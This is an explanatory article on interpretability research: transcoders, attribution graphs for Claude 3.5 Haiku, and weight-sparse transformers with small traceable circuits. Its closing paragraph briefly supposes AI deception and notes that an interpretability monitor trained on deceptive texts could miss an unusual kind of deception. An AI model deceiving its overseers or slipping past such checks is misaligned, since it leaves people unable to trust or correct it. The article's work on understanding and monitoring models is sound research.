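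Letting features skip layers makes the explanation shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the explanation for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged the chain into features in the first layer, but it also hid a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. If the model has such a loop, the shorter explanation is wrong about how the model works.

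The transcoder by itself is a poor substitute for the neurons. When the largest version, with 10 million features, replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer model, the model chose the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out prompts with very predictable continuations, so the two would probably agree more often on ordinary text.

They therefore repair the stand-in separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the transcoder's error at every token and layer, and add the errors back as fixed numbers. They also hold the attention, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, at its recorded values. The repaired version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

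The transcoder is far larger than any explanation it helps produce. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The transcoder would contain about 400 billion numbers, more than 40 times as many as Gemma 2 9B itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku naming the capital of the state where Dallas is located. The graph shows the model reaching "Austin" in two steps, rather than recalling an answer memorised from a similar question in its training text. Features for Dallas being in Texas become active, and they lead to features for Austin being the capital of Texas.

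An attribution graph has nodes for the tokens in the prompt, the active features and the likely outputs. It also has error nodes, which stand for the corrections that the researchers added. Each edge shows how much one node contributes to another:

contribution = strength of the first node × weight of the connection

Because the attention is fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.2 from the Texas features, 0.6 from features for capital cities and 0.2 from an error node. The Texas features then supply 60 percent of its input. If this feature supplies half of the input to the output "Austin", the path from the Texas features through it accounts for 30 percent of that output's input. Researchers add up the shares from all such paths to find which nodes matter most.

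Anthropic tested the explanation by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised answer about Dallas wouldn't change this way.

### Pruning and grouping

The full graph is too large to read. In Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features are active for each token, so a 20-token prompt has roughly 4,700 active features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by removing the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains 20 percent less of the behaviour.

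The figures are for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts that the graph still shows, rather than from errors or removed nodes.

| Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. At ten words per edge, 20,000 edges would take 13 hours to read, so the researchers also group similar nodes by hand. In another acronym prompt, about a "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the letter D mattered for the acronym, so they combined the three features into one box. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried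 could produce all the groups they needed.

The final diagram may have only about ten boxes, so a person can read it in a minute. Nobody has measured how much of the behaviour these short diagrams explain. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

Anthropic says that understanding a graph takes a few hours, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. Each graph covers only one token of the output. At three hours per word, explaining a 500-word answer would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

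### What the graphs miss

Fixing the attention removes an important part of the explanation. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model drew on that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. The same would happen with the Harry Potter example, so the graphs leave out the main step in one of the simplest known circuits. Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

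*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover attention. It explains the link between two words by the interactions between features at one word and features at the other. If 235 features are active at each word, there are up to about 55,000 pairs. A later OpenAI paper credits this work with progress but says the results aren't usually simple, because the computation is spread across several attention heads.

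The errors can also hide the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues studied a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing software. The request was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A third problem is that the graphs show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. They are on by default, and recognising a famous name switches them off. A graph explaining why the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan would have to include these features even though they are off. Tens of millions of features are off for any prompt, and researchers have to guess which ones matter.

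The researchers also checked whether the graphs predict what happens when they change a feature. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but became much worse over many layers, so a graph is less reliable for long chains of steps than for neighbouring ones.

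### Graphs for other models

Anthropic released its circuit tracing software with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), so others could make graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other groups. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder for the open model OLMo, with a language model writing the labels.

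A more independent check looks for the same steps without a transcoder. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces circuits through the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, it sorts the key neurons into six groups. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and another to various places in Texas, so the group's label is approximate.

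Finding such a circuit in another company's model, with different units, makes it less likely that the two steps are an artefact of Anthropic's method. Neurons also have no reconstruction error. However, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons on their measures, including accuracy and how easily people could interpret the units. This may be partly because they simplified the neurons by setting weak activations to zero.

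### Training with most weights at zero

Attribution graphs are complicated partly because each neuron in an ordinary model connects to thousands of others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoid this by training models in which each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the share they keep, from all the weights at the start to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also set three quarters of the activations at each point to zero.

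The models learned from Python code. To measure how simple the models were, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. They used the mask method from the previous section and froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights that connect its parts.

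They then did the same with an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Their similar performance makes this a fair comparison, since a less capable model might have had smaller circuits simply because it had learned less.

### Nine connections

The circuit for closing quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In Python, a string that starts with a double quotation mark has to end with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

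- In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive for either kind of opening mark. A second neuron becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

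Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation includes why the attention goes where it does. It is also very short in bits. If the model had a billion possible weights, 30 bits would be enough to locate one. Adding 16 bits for each weight's value would bring the total for the nine connections to about 410 bits, or about 50 characters of plain text.

The researchers found that the circuit still does the task when they freeze the rest of the model, and that the model does much worse when they remove only the circuit. The task is easier than it sounds, because the model only has to choose between two closing marks. The nine connections therefore don't explain how the model detects that the string is about to end. After pruning a model, the researchers rescale its outputs to correct its confidence, and they aren't sure that this is justified.

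Explanations were less complete for larger tasks. One circuit tracks whether a variable in a program holds a set or a piece of text. Gao and colleagues could describe its two main steps but couldn't separate it completely into parts with clear meanings. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Knowing the task beforehand also makes a circuit easier to trace. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit, so someone who didn't know the task could probably follow them all and work out what they do. But the parts involved in a circuit for counting brackets have about 1,500 connections, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

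### The price of simplicity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little speed when scattered entries are zero. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect models like these ever to match the best dense ones.

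For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because training has more places to put those weights. But so far the researchers have had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They found the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and changed it from double to single. Applying the translated change to the dense model made it much more likely to produce a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used small models with four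 layers, so they show that the idea can work but not that it will work on a large model.

The later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated method to look for an explanation of each weight. It reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models have one, far more than in a dense model from the Pythia family. The related abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* explains that such tests should use all the training text rather than one task, because the same part can do different things in different contexts. A weight that looks simple in the quotation-mark circuit may therefore do other things elsewhere.

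### From one prompt to a rule

An attribution graph for the Dallas prompt explains one answer. A rule such as "the model finds the state, then its capital" would explain thousands of answers, but only if the same parts of the model are active whenever the rule applies and the connections between them stay the same from one prompt to the next.

Anthropic's features often fail the first requirement. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features in larger transcoders covered fewer of the prompts. Researchers can group the features for "during" by hand, but the group may contain different features each time.

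The connections between features are also hard to explain briefly. A transcoder has a fixed weight between any two features, but millions of features share the same activations, so almost every pair has some weight. Many of these weights never matter because the two features are never active together. Researchers can remove them by giving more importance to pairs that are often active together, but this can hide real connections, because a feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it.

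Addition is an unusual case because researchers can check all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer along one path and finds the last digit along another. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had found the last digit by adding the remaining 9 to itself. By the same rule, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The rule therefore predicts the effect of such changes only some of the time.

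The full account of addition is also long. In Anthropic's smaller model, 2,931 features are prominent in these sums. Reading a ten-word label for each would take about two hours, while someone could read all 10,000 answers in 40 minutes. Unlike the list of answers, the labels describe how the model gets its answers, but they aren't a summary. They may also be wrong. When the researchers labelled features using ordinary text, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5, and found the mistake only because they could check every sum.

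The best evidence that a small circuit can amount to a rule comes from OpenAI's bracket counter. The model's task is to close a Python list with the correct number of brackets, either one or two. According to Gao and colleagues, it calculates the average number of opening brackets per token and writes two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a flat list with one has 0.05, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model should close it with only one bracket.

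The sparse model did make this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the researchers put an extra opening bracket in a comment before it, as the rule predicts. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. The short explanation predicted errors on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find it, which a summary like "it counts brackets" would not have done.

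### The same task in other words

A rule should also hold when the wording changes. Results from translation, an extreme form of rewording, are mixed. When Anthropic asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same central features for smallness and opposites became active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

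*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) instead looks at how attention heads communicate, tracing a circuit for each prompt without a replacement model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. Circuits for different languages shared components, but the signals between those components were specific to each language. Similar languages had more similar circuits. Both studies may be right, since a model can share concepts between languages and still use different signals to move them around. But someone who had learned the signals for English couldn't simply reuse them for another language.

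Rewording a sentence also changes the positions of its words. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that existing methods for finding circuits assume a circuit is the same at every position in the text. If it isn't, a circuit averaged over many sentences may not accurately describe how the model processes any of them. Quanta Magazine reports that models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no obvious reason.

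The 50 questions about state capitals were all worded in the same style, so they can test whether a circuit that works for Texas also works for Ohio, but not whether it works when the question is worded differently. A direct test would take the circuit for one wording, freeze everything else in the model, and measure how often the circuit still gives the right answer with a different wording. Researchers could compare the result with the circuit's score on new questions in the original wording.

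### Adding up the accounts

Even if every circuit were a reliable rule, there might be too many to explain. Suppose a sparse model has 10 million nonzero weights, and each of its circuits uses nine that no other circuit needs. It would have about 1.1 million circuits, and at one working day each, a researcher would need over 4,000 years to explain them all. The figure would change if circuits shared weights, but sharing makes each circuit harder to explain separately. Models also have many rare skills, which makes the problem worse.

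Machines could do much of this work, as they already do for labels, and Gao and colleagues expect large circuits to require it. But there are difficulties besides size. In a comment on leogao's post about the OpenAI paper, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

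Researchers have suggested training a sparse model, bridged to a large dense one, only on texts that involve something important, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take much less computing and leave fewer circuits to understand. But a sparse model trained this way, like a direction for honesty, could miss an unusual kind of deception.
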